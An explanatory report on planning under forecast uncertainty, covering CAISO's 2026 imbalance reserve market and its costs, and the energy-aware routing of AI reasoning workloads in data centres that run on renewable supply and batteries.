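The benefit depends on how much forecasts improve and on what the operator can still change. *Stochastic Economic Dispatch with Battery Energy Storage considering Wind and Load Uncertainty* (Lamichhane and Dubey, 2025) cites evidence that wind forecast errors can grow by up to 35% over longer horizons. In its tests on a 39-node grid, batteries that could change their output after the forecast error became known reduced both costs and wasted wind power. The savings were larger when the grid had more wind.

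Tuohy and colleagues' Irish model similarly revises the schedule every one, three or six hours. More frequent planning needs less reserve because forecast errors have less time to grow. Replanning every three hours was cheaper than every six. Hourly planning appeared to cost more than three-hourly planning, but Tuohy and colleagues attribute this to the model's assumption that forecasts are perfect until the next revision, which gives three-hourly planning three hours of perfect foresight and hourly planning only one. They expect hourly planning to be cheaper in practice.

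Better forecasts partly substitute for better planning. In another study of Ireland, Mc Garrigle (2014) found that more accurate wind forecasts clearly reduced costs under deterministic scheduling, but saved less when the schedule already allowed for uncertainty.

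## California's market for forecast-error reserves

On May 1, 2026, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, began buying a reserve whose size depends on the spread of its forecast errors. CAISO still schedules power plants for a single forecast of net load, but it also pays suppliers to keep capacity available in case that forecast is wrong. On the same day, PacifiCorp, a utility serving several western states, joined the day-ahead market with its two grid areas, PacifiCorp East and PacifiCorp West.

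The new product, the imbalance reserve, covers both errors in the day-ahead forecast of net load and changes within the hour that hourly schedules leave out, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026). Upward reserve is capacity that can produce more if net load is higher than expected, and downward reserve can produce less if it is lower.

A supplier earns the payment whether or not CAISO uses the reserve, and in return must offer the capacity in the next day's real-time market. A 50-megawatt plant that sells 30 megawatts of upward reserve can sell at most 20 megawatts of day-ahead energy in the same hour. CAISO therefore chooses energy and reserves in one optimisation.

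### Turning past errors into a requirement

CAISO sets each area's requirement for every hour at a chosen percentile of forecast errors. Suppose it has 200 past errors for the same hour, sorted from the largest overestimate of net load to the largest underestimate. The 90th percentile is roughly the 180th error, and its size gives the upward requirement. The 10th percentile, roughly the 20th error, gives the downward one. Only five of the 200 errors lie above the 97.5th percentile, so a requirement set there depends on a few days with large underestimates.

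The next figures are an illustration, not CAISO's data. The forecast is 25,000 megawatts in every case, and errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The upward requirement, in megawatts, is:

| Percentile | Standard deviation of 1,000 | Standard deviation of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 670 | 1,350 |
| 90th | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| 97.5th | 1,960 | 3,920 |

Doubling the standard deviation doubles the requirement, even if the mean forecast stays the same. Moving from the 90th to the 97.5th percentile raises the requirement by about half.

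CAISO also uses a demand curve, so it can buy less than the full requirement when reserves are expensive. CAISO's market monitor explains in *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026) that the curve assumes a reserve shortfall will force CAISO to break its rules on contingency reserves, with a penalty of at least $247 per megawatt-hour.

If that penalty were the only input, a megawatt at the 90th percentile would be worth 10% of $247, or about $25. At a reserve price of $40, CAISO would stop buying at about the 84th percentile, where the chance of needing another megawatt is 40/247. In the first column of the illustration, it would buy about 990 megawatts instead of 1,280. This is the newsvendor rule again, with the reserve price as the cost of having too much.

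### Testing whether the power can get through

The day-ahead optimisation also checks whether the network could carry the extra power. It assumes that only a fraction of the reserves, which CAISO calls the deployment factor, will run at once. Suppose a line out of one district has room for another 90 megawatts. CAISO could buy at most 90 megawatts of upward reserve there with a factor of 100%, but up to 200 with a factor of 45%, because 45% of 200 is 90. The lower factor gives CAISO more cheap reserves to choose from, but the line may not have room to deliver all the power needed from them on the day.

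Batteries have a similar setting, the envelope multiplier, which determines how much stored energy the market sets aside for each reserve it buys. In a simplified case with a multiplier of 45%, a battery with 45 megawatt-hours available could sell 100 megawatts of upward reserve for an hour but deliver that much power for only 27 minutes.

### How much protection to buy

Before the launch, CAISO changed the percentile for upward reserves from the 97.5th to the 90th and the percentile for downward reserves from the 2.5th to the 10th. It also lowered the deployment factor from 60% to 45% and reduced the envelope multiplier to 45% in the main day-ahead market. It raised the multiplier to 100% for residual unit commitment, a later step in which CAISO compares the market's schedule with its own forecast and buys more capacity to fill any gap.

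The monitor supported the reductions and wanted the lowest possible values for all three settings. It recommended raising them only if operating data showed a clear need that justified the cost. Its best evidence was what CAISO's operators had done before the new product existed. They used to allow for forecast errors by adding megawatts to the demand figure in residual unit commitment, and on the vast majority of days they chose the 75th percentile or lower. For 2024, the staff of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, give a breakdown in CAISO's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026):

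| Percentile the operators covered | Share of hours in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 97.5th | 3% |
| 75th | 29% |
| 50th | 20% |
| No adjustment | 48% |

The monitor also thought the $247 penalty was too high, because CAISO has other ways to deal with an error on the day. If a shortfall cost $50, for example, a reserve priced at $12.50 would be worth buying only up to the 75th percentile. The monitor also saw no evidence that higher values of the other two settings would make reserves more deliverable. Nothing in the real-time market makes battery operators save charge for the reserves they have sold.

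Commission staff were more worried about customers paying twice. California's utilities sign resource adequacy contracts, which require power plants to offer their capacity both day-ahead and in real time. A plant with such a contract can now earn a second payment for an offer it already had to make. The staff estimated that the new products, even with the reduced settings, would cost about $508 million a year, while forecasts of the wider market's benefits to California ranged from $100 million to $200 million. They wanted a percentile below the 90th and suggested 30% for both the deployment factor and the envelope multiplier.

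The commission's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, wanted the 75th and 25th percentiles. It estimated costs from one simulated day, March 12, and multiplied by 365:

| Percentiles | Upward cost per day | Downward cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th and 25th | $45,000 | $1,000 | $17 million |
| 90th and 10th | $176,000 | $7,000 | $66 million |
| 97.5th and 2.5th | $348,000 | $92,000 | $160 million |

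These are rough figures. The office read some of the inputs off a graph, and the monitor had warned that the simulations used unrealistic data.

CAISO objected that such estimates treated the reserve's entire cost as new. It said customers already paid for similar services through real-time imbalance costs, capacity contracts and uplift (extra charges that cover plants' costs when market prices don't). The Public Advocates Office replied that CAISO had never estimated how much the reserve would reduce those costs.

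Southern California Edison, a large utility, wanted a lower requirement for California but thought other regions should judge their own risks. The monitor made a similar suggestion because areas without California's capacity contracts may have fewer backup resources in real time.

The California Energy Storage Alliance, a trade group, did not oppose the launch settings but thought they undermined the product. It argued that CAISO would buy reserves from plants behind full transmission lines and from batteries without enough charge. The alliance expected that operators would then have little confidence in the reserves and keep adding megawatts manually, which could cost customers more than buying reserves under the original settings. It preferred to limit costs through the demand curve.

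The 2024 record supports the monitor's position on ordinary days. But operators wanted the 97.5th percentile in 288 hours that year, so the record better supports a requirement that changes with the risk than one that stays low all year. CAISO partly adopted this approach by buying extra reserves on hot days.

### Amounts, prices and transfers since May

The reserves have been cheap so far. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, puts total payments from May to July at $10.6 million, including $7.9 million for upward reserves. Reserve prices were below $5 per megawatt-hour in most hours, while day-ahead energy averaged about $26. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May Report* (2026) shows average reserve prices for the month below $1.50 in California and PacifiCorp East, but $7.50 in PacifiCorp West, mostly because of some volatile days at the start. At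 these prices, CAISO would rarely have bought less under the demand curve.

California and PacifiCorp East met their full requirements throughout May. PacifiCorp West fell short on seven days, by an average of 6 megawatts or less.

CAISO's *Monthly EDAM Performance Report* (2026) puts the cost of upward reserves for California at about $1.7 million in each of May and June. The cost of downward reserves fell from $1.25 million in May to $0.36 million in June. At the combined rate for those two months, California would spend about $30 million a year, less than half of what the Public Advocates Office estimated for the same percentiles. However, May and June were mild, and average day-ahead energy prices in California almost doubled in July.

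Gas plants supplied about 58% of upward reserves, and solar farms about 12%. The market had scheduled these solar farms below their forecast output, so they had room to produce more. Wind and solar together supplied about 75% of downward reserves, since they can easily reduce their output.

Requirements were highest in the morning and evening, when solar output changes fastest, and California accounted for about 70% of the total. Commission staff compared upward requirements and purchases for two individual hours, and CAISO's *ISO’s Responses to Stakeholder Comments for June’s report* (2026) reproduces the figures, in megawatts:

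| Area | Required, June 11 | Bought there | Required, August 4 | Bought there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 875 | 1,017 | 896 | 1,216 |
| PacifiCorp East | 440 | 340 | 276 | 0 |
| PacifiCorp West | 43 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 1,357 | 1,357 | 1,215 | 1,216 |

California sold reserves to the other two areas in both hours, and on August 4 its suppliers covered all three areas. Over May as a whole, California exported upward reserves and imported downward ones. PacifiCorp East generally did the opposite, and PacifiCorp West imported both. Transfers reached about 600 megawatts, a limit shared by reserves and energy. CAISO reports that sharing reserves reduces the total requirement, because forecast errors in different places partly cancel out.

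### Extra purchases on hot days

CAISO can add to its 90th-percentile protection when it expects high demand. If it expects demand to peak between 37,000 and 41,999 megawatts, it aims for half of the 97.5th-percentile requirement, and at 42,000 megawatts or more, it aims for the full requirement. It subtracts the imbalance reserves it has already bought from this target and adds the difference to the demand figure in residual unit commitment. The capacity it buys at that stage is a separate product called reliability capacity.

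*CAISO’s load-balancing EDAM math doesn’t add up, says CPUC staff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that on August 12 commission staff questioned why CAISO had added 592 megawatts in one hour on June 11 and about 3,590 on August 4, when the market had already met its requirements. CAISO answered that the staff had used the wrong percentile. For June 11, half of the 97.5th-percentile requirement was 1,610 megawatts, and CAISO had bought 1,017. For August 4, the full requirement was 4,487 megawatts, and CAISO had bought 896 for its own area. It had stopped counting reserves bought for the other areas after June 11.

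This explains the arithmetic, but the staff also asked how moving from the 90th to the 97.5th percentile could make the requirement five times as large. If forecast errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the requirement would be about 1.5 times as large. That ratio fits the trials before the launch, in which using the lower percentile cut purchases by 30–40%. A ratio of five could arise if, for instance, the forecast was too low by around 4,500 megawatts in one hour out of twenty and errors in the other nineteen had a standard deviation of about 550 megawatts. Alternatively, the two figures may come from different methods.

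If the tail is that heavy, the choice of percentile matters much more than it does in the illustration, and a planner who knew only the standard deviation would set the requirement badly at either percentile.

### How often California needed the reserves

It is hard to tell how useful the reserves were on the day. The Six Cities, a group of southern Californian municipal utilities, cited a CAISO presentation showing that the market had used the reserves very little, and asked whether CAISO was buying the right amount. CAISO replied that it was still evaluating how often it used them.

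Low use alone would not prove that CAISO bought too much. If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, CAISO would need the whole upward reserve in only one hour in ten and would use a little over a quarter of it on average. Reserves can also go unused because something cheaper is available in real time, and the monitor cites this as a reason to buy less.

Availability may be a more serious problem. Commission staff cited a CAISO presentation that put the real-time availability of upward reserves at only 80%. They asked why, but CAISO had no explanation yet. The shortfall would fit the storage alliance's warning, but it could equally come from ordinary plant failures.

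CAISO's strongest evidence that the reserves help is that operators now add fewer megawatts by hand. They made adjustments in 139 hours in July 2026, compared with 452 in July 2025, and Hildebrandt reports that the average adjustment over all hours fell from 835 megawatts to 125. Operators made no adjustments in May and made them in 19 hours in June.

The new reserves may not be the only reason operators made fewer adjustments. Commission staff noted in April that adjustments had already been declining before the launch, and CAISO's rule for when to make them also changed. Upward capacity purchases in residual unit commitment rose to an average of 1,550 megawatts an hour from May to July, from 1,470 a year earlier, and almost all of this was for California.

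Operators also still make some manual corrections in the real-time markets. The Energy Authority, a power-trading company owned by public utilities, noticed that operators had raised demand figures significantly in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets during busy periods in July. It asked why the reserves and reliability capacity had not been enough. CAISO added a discussion of the practice to its July report and said it would consider analysing the causes further.

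### Whether the reserves save more than they cost

The results so far do not show whether the reserves save more than they cost. CAISO's *Cost savings for participants in both markets continue to grow* estimates that the extended day-ahead market saved $32.77 million in power production costs between May and September, but this figure covers everything the new market does, including energy trades between areas. CAISO also says it cannot reliably separate the cost of building the wider market from the cost of the changes that introduced the reserves.

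Subtracting the $10.6 million in reserve payments from these savings would not give the net benefit either, because the payments and the savings cover different periods. The payments are also partly a transfer from customers to power plants that would have been available anyway. If a plant receives $1,000 for an offer it already had to make, customers pay $1,000 more, but production costs stay the same.

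The market's total for reliability capacity was about $10 million a month both before and after the launch, but much more of it is now actually paid. Before May, plants with resource adequacy contracts had to offer this capacity at zero and received no payment for it, so only about 2% of the total was paid. These plants can now charge for it, and they have agreed to return only about 2% of California's payments to the utilities. Reliability capacity and imbalance reserves together cost roughly $42 million from May to July, or about $165 million a year at that rate. That is a third of the commission staff's estimate but still far more than customers paid for such capacity before. Customers could eventually get some of the money back if plants accept lower prices in future capacity contracts.

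A proper test would run the market twice for the same days, with and without imbalance reserves, and then run both schedules through the real-time market using the actual net load. The version without reserves should include the adjustments operators would have made by hand because, as in the studies of unit commitment, a comparison with an unprotected plan would overstate the benefit of the reserves. The test should count fuel, plant starts, reliability capacity and the cost of any shortage, and report customers' bills separately. Further runs at the 75th and 97.5th percentiles would address the dispute over how much to buy.

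CAISO staff have already tried this on a small scale, rerunning a few days from early May without the reserve requirements, mainly to see how the reserves affected energy prices. Commission staff asked for the results, but CAISO gave no figures in its reply. It thought early May was too unsettled to be representative and that a later, more stable period would be more informative.

The choice of test days could decide the result. Reserves between the 75th and 90th percentiles can help in at most a quarter of hours, and those between the 90th and 97.5th in at most a tenth. The expensive errors probably fall on a few hot days, so a test on a few mild days could easily miss them. CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2026) lists peak demand of 50,335 megawatts for September and 46,786 for October, both well above July's 43,625. Those two months would be a harder test of the reserves than May was.

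## Running AI models on renewable energy and a battery

A data centre with its own wind or solar supply has to match supply and demand, as a grid operator does, but a battery lets it store a surplus for later. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (Ellis-Mohr, Hartman and Varshney, 2026) analyses how much extra energy such a centre must buy. Tasks arrive at random, each with a deadline and a maximum acceptable chance of error. A router chooses which of several reasoning models handles each task and how long the model may run. These models write out intermediate steps before answering. Renewable energy charges the battery and the tasks drain it. When the battery would otherwise fall below zero, the operator buys just enough auxiliary energy, such as grid power, to prevent that.

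The router in the analysis starts every task as soon as it arrives, on whichever model can finish it in time using the least energy. Which model uses less energy depends on how hard the task is. In the numerical example, the easiest task takes 311 joules on a model with 1 billion parameters and 429 on one with 10 billion. The hardest takes 1,023 joules on the small model and 947 on the large one, because the small model has to generate about seven times as many tokens.

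### Purchases and the lowest point of the battery

Suppose a battery starts empty, and supply minus demand over five steps is −3, +5, −4, −2 and +1. If the battery could go below zero, its level would be −3, 2, −2, −4 and −3, with a low of −4. Because it can't, the operator buys 3 units in the first step and 1 in the fourth, a total of 4.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prove that the two figures always match. Each purchase raises the rest of the battery's path by the amount bought, so the operator has to buy again only when the unconstrained path reaches a new low, and then buys just the difference between that low and the previous one. No plan can buy less, because purchases must at least cover the deepest deficit.

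This turns a problem about many small purchases into one about the lowest point of a random path. Let m be the drift, the average of supply minus demand per step, and s the standard deviation of that difference. If the steps are independent, the central limit theorem implies that the path's level after t steps is approximately normal, with mean mt and standard deviation s√t. Donsker's theorem extends this result to the whole path, which matters because the lowest point may come at any time. Over many steps, the path behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random path with the same drift and spread. Formulas already exist for how low Brownian motion goes.

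The variance s² is the variance of supply plus the variance of demand. If tasks arrive as a Poisson process, the variance of demand is the average number of tasks per step times the average squared energy of a task. A task that uses ten times as much energy as another therefore adds a hundred times as much to the variance.

### Shortage, balance and surplus

Over a long horizon of T steps, expected purchases are approximately:

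shortage (m below 0): |m|T + s²/(2|m|)

exact balance (m = 0): s × √(2T/π)

surplus (m above 0): s²/(2m)

The formula for exact balance follows from symmetry. Once the path first touches a level −z, it is equally likely to end above or below that level. The chance of ever reaching −z is therefore twice the chance of ending below it, so the deepest deficit has the same distribution as the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s√T. The average of that absolute value is s√(2T/π).

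With a surplus, the path eventually climbs away from zero and purchases stop. The formula matches the heavy-traffic limit of Kingman's formula for the mean wait in a queue, where the server's average spare time per job replaces the surplus.

In a shortage, purchases equal the total shortfall plus the energy left in the battery at the end. The second term of the formula is the average of this leftover energy. A plan based on averages omits it because it assumes that the operator uses every unit of renewable energy as it arrives.

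For s = 20, the exact version of the formula gives these expected purchases:

| Steps | Drift −1 | Drift 0 | Drift +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 216 | 160 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 1,193 | 505 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 1,596 | 200 |

Over 10,000 steps, a plan based on means predicts purchases of 10,000 units of energy in a shortage and none in the other two cases. The prediction for the shortage is only 2% too low. When supply and demand balance on average, the plan misses the entire cost of buying energy. Even the average purchase understates the risk in that case, because one run in twenty needs more than about 3,900 units.

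Drift overtakes fluctuation when |m|T equals s√(2T/π). Squaring both sides and solving for T gives

crossover horizon = 2s²/(πm²)

which is about 255 steps for a drift of −1. Halving the drift makes the crossover four times as late. At 255 steps a mean-based plan would predict purchases of 255 units, while the exact formula gives about 409.

### How much renewable supply to contract for

If the operator can choose the average supply, the best choice depends on the variance. Suppose energy left in the battery at the end has no value. Adding one unit of renewable supply to every step then helps only until the last purchase, because the extra energy that arrives later goes unused. When average supply exactly matches average demand, the last purchase comes halfway through the horizon on average, so only half of the extra supply replaces purchases.

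Matching supply to average demand is therefore best only if auxiliary energy costs exactly twice as much as renewable energy. If it costs less, a planned shortage is cheaper. If it costs ten times as much, the best surplus is about 0.44 units a step, given s = 20 and 10,000 steps. With renewable energy priced at 1 per unit, the surplus costs about 4,400 and the auxiliary energy still needed costs about 4,600. The total of about 9,000 compares with about 16,000 for auxiliary energy when supply equals average demand. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the best surplus.

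Variance can also change which model the router should use. Suppose one task arrives per step on average, and renewable supply averages 10 units per step with a standard deviation of 10. Model A uses 10 units per task on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and model B always uses 10.2. A router that compares only means chooses A, but over 1,000 steps A needs about 620 units of auxiliary energy and B only about 470. Over longer periods, B's average shortage of 0.2 units per step accumulates, and beyond about 4,300 steps A needs less auxiliary energy.

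### When the router makes mistakes

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues simulated the system for 10,000 seconds, with one task arriving per second on average. They set the average renewable supply equal to the demand of a router that always picks the model that uses the least energy, about 594 joules a second. Then they made the router choose a worse model with some probability and averaged 100 runs at each error rate.

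With no errors, purchases grew with the square root of time, as the formula for exact balance predicts. With errors, purchases followed the same curve at first and then began to grow linearly. Each error wastes only a little energy, but these losses always add up, while random surpluses and shortages partly cancel.

Their settings make s about 890 joules. By the balance formula, fluctuations create a shortfall of about 71 kilojoules over the 10,000 seconds, or 1.2% of all the energy the tasks use. A router that used 2% more energy than necessary would create a shortfall of 119 kilojoules over the same period, and this shortfall would exceed the one from fluctuations after about an hour. At least under these assumptions, estimating mean energy use accurately therefore matters more in the long run than accounting for fluctuations.

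The simulation checks the formulas but gives little evidence about real data centres. The models are abstract, the supply figures are independent random draws, and every model stops as soon as it has done enough work to meet the error limit. Real routers can't determine that point in advance, as the measurements of answer length show. An operator who noticed the higher average demand could also contract for more renewable supply, which would remove the drift but not the waste.

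Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that a larger router may choose models more accurately, but running it takes energy and time, and the delay can rule out a slow, efficient model that would otherwise have met the deadline. *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* (2026) likewise recommends measuring the router's energy use together with that of the model it selects.

### Calm spells that last

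The formulas assume that each step's supply is independent of the last, which is not true of wind. *XWind* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between one hour's output and the next across 235 European wind farms, and about the same between successive 15-minute periods in Belgium.

Consider a milder case, in which each step keeps on average 90% of the previous step's departure from the mean. This is a first-order autocorrelation of 0.9. A source that switches between high and low output, staying in each state for 20 steps on average, has the same value. The variance of a long sum then includes the covariances between steps, which multiply it by

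1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19

The standard deviation at each step is still 20, but the path now behaves as if it were about 87. Expected purchases over 10,000 steps become:

| Drift | Independent steps | Autocorrelation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10,200 | 13,400 |
| 0 | 1,600 | 7,000 |
| +1 | 200 | 3,400 |

The crossover horizon also grows by a factor of 19, from 255 steps to about 4,800. If only the supply is correlated and it accounts for half of the variance, as in the simulation, the factor is 10.

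Ellis-Mohr and colleagues acknowledge that real supply is correlated. They conjecture that much of the pattern is predictable, that operators can shift work to allow for it, and that the remaining variation may be closer to independent. This depends on operators being able to act on the forecast. If a calm week is predictable but the tasks cannot wait or move elsewhere, the battery still runs down and the operator has to buy energy.

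Forecast errors can be correlated too. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) predicted the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their best model's errors at successive steps had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.90. These errors are within a single forecast, so an operator who revised the forecast at every step would probably see less correlation. Even so, these correlations give the conjecture little support.

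In that study, ignoring the correlation led to too much protection instead of too little. Yao and colleagues sized a reserve to cover the largest forecast error over the next day, aiming for it to fall short 10% of the time. When they simulated each hour independently, the reserve was 9.43 kilowatts and fell short only 3.3% of the time. They then kept the same forecast distribution for each hour but made the simulated values rise and fall together as past errors had. The reserve dropped to 7.59 kilowatts, and its cost, including shortfalls, fell by 10.6%.

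The two results are consistent because a reserve has to cover the worst single hour, while a battery has to cover the total error over many hours. An extreme hour is more likely among 24 independent hours than among 24 that move together, but correlated errors add up instead of cancelling. A planner therefore needs to know how the hours are related, as well as the mean and variance of each.

### A battery that can fill up

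Ellis-Mohr and colleagues assume unlimited storage. With a real battery, some of the energy from a long surplus has nowhere to go, so it can't offset a later shortage. For a battery that holds b units, in exact balance, the Brownian approximation gives long-run purchases of

s²/(2b) per step

With s = 20 and a capacity of 1,000, the long-run purchase rate is 0.2 units a step. If the battery starts empty, expected purchases are about 2,300 units over 10,000 steps and 20,300 over 100,000. With unlimited storage, they would be about 1,600 and 5,000.

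Purchases now grow linearly even when the average supply is exactly right, which weakens the claim that only the mean matters in the long run. With independent steps, the system buys 0.2 units a step, still much less than the 1 unit a step needed to cover an average shortage of that size. But if the source alternated between 20 units above and 20 below its mean, staying in each state for 20 steps on average, a system with the same battery would need nearly 3 units of auxiliary energy a step. Fluctuations would then require more purchased energy than a shortage of 1 unit a step would by itself, however long the system ran.

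Koksal, Barry and Sel (2026), in *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers*, turn this into a rule for choosing capacity. In their model supply is constant and demand varies, but the battery responds in the same way to the difference between them. They ask how far supply must exceed average demand to keep the chance of running short in any step below ε. For a large battery the answer is approximately

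required surplus = long-run variance × ln(1/ε) / (2b)

where the long-run variance includes the effect of autocorrelation. For the 1,000-unit battery and a chance of one in a thousand, the required surplus is about 1.4 units a step if the steps are independent and about 26 if their autocorrelation is 0.9. To get back to 1.4, the operator would need a battery 19 times as large.

Without a battery, normally distributed demand requires a surplus of about three standard deviations, or 61 units, in both cases. The first units of storage are the most useful. If demand is independent from step to step, each unit of storage replaces one unit of surplus until the surplus has fallen by about half. After that, shortages usually come from several bad steps in a row, and each additional unit of storage helps less. Koksal and colleagues found both patterns in power records from three production data centres,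 which ran scientific computing, AI training and cloud services.

### Letting some of the work wait

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues analyse a router that never delays a task, even when the battery is empty and the deadline is hours away. They also count all of a task's energy use at the moment the task arrives, which they prove can only overstate energy purchases.

Postponing work has much the same effect as letting the battery go below zero by the amount of energy postponed. If average supply equals average demand and storage is unlimited, allowing up to 500 units of work to wait at any time, with newer tasks replacing those that reach their deadlines, reduces expected purchases from about 1,600 to 1,150 units over 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, the reduction is only from about 16,000 to 15,500, because the operator gains the benefit only once. With a 1,000-unit battery, the benefit recurs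 because the waiting work adds to the usable storage, and purchases fall by a third for as long as the system runs.

How long work can wait depends on its type. A person in a conversation expects an answer in seconds, while an overnight batch of documents can run at any time before morning. *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* proposes moving batch work to other times or regions and keeping conversations where the server has already cached their text. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) finds that batch jobs make a data centre's total power use steadier because they can use processors left idle when interactive demand falls.

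### Routing by energy supply

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues name variance-aware dispatch as a design goal but do not build or test a policy for it. They suggest a future router could use large models when energy is plentiful and efficient ones when the battery is low. That rule would respond to the battery's current level without needing a forecast of the variance.

Reddy and colleagues at Microsoft built a router that responds to current conditions in a similar way. XWind divides language-model requests among computing sites at wind farms. They tested it on 64 graphics processors representing three sites, with a two-hour wind record in which the largest site lost about half of its power. All the routers in this comparison used the same method of adjusting processors at each site:

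| How the router divided requests | 99th percentile of completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 546 |
| Number of active processors | 443 |
| Recent delay per token | 31 |
| Active processors × clock speed | 14 |
| Processors × clock speed, corrected for delay (XWind) | 7.9 |

Fixed shares failed because the router kept sending the largest site half of all requests even after its power had dropped. The improvement comes from measuring what each site can do now. XWind does not use the spread of a wind forecast, and the test assumes perfect knowledge of available power at 15-minute intervals.

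The spread does affect an earlier decision, how many processors to install. Reddy and colleagues suggest sizing each site to a low percentile of its wind output, such as the 20th. For groups of sites near three European data centres, the total power available would then be above 70% of what the installed processors need 87–89% of the time. Using the 10th percentile raises this to more than 97%, but the sites hold fewer processors. Combining four sites in different countries reduced the coefficient of variation of wind output by 36%. Four equal, independent sites would reduce it by 50%, so some calm weather affects several of them at once.

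Other routers choose where to send requests based on carbon emissions. Bernhard and Yardimci (2026), in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, replayed a year of grid data and estimated that sending requests to cleaner regions would cut processor emissions by 50.9% compared with rotating through the regions in turn. This gain comes from predicting which region will be cleaner, not from using the prediction's uncertainty. *GAR* (2026), another carbon-aware router, leaves renewable energy forecasts to future work.

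Moving requests also requires preparation, because the destination must already have the right model in memory. *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats loading a model like starting a power plant. In its simulation of three data centres with limited power, planning 30 minutes ahead served 95.4% of demand, and keeping models in fixed locations served 97.7%. Planning the whole period at once served all demand, but it used exact future values for demand, prices and power limits. With uncertain demand, an operator would have to decide how many spare copies to load, which again means choosing a quantile of demand to cover.

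Two later systems do use the spread. *Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Battery-Assisted Grid-Import Smoothing* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) schedules a battery to smooth the power an AI data centre draws from the grid. It plans over several demand scenarios and penalises the CVaR of sudden changes. In a 10,000-minute simulation, it cost 18% less than a conventional forecast combined with a standard solver.

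The researchers also trained the forecaster to reduce scheduling costs instead of forecast errors. Its forecasts had a larger average error, 241 kilowatts against 180, but led to a slightly lower cost. The new forecaster cut the cost by only about 1%, and the new scheduler produced the rest of the saving. Since the standard solver also planned with scenarios, the comparison does not show how much accounting for the spread reduced the cost. The system also has no renewable supply.

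*Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (Liu, Figini and Paolone, 2026) comes closer to the setting that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe. It simulates a data centre with solar panels, a battery and batch work that can wait. An upper layer uses scenarios to plan electricity trades, computing and battery use every 15 minutes. A lower layer corrects the plan every minute, using limits on the likely error that it updates as conditions change. Liu and colleagues report that adding the lower layer substantially reduced departures from the planned power use and the resulting charges. They compare two layers with one, so the reduction may come mainly from correcting the plan every minute. Their controller also decides only when to run batch work and does not choose among reasoning models.
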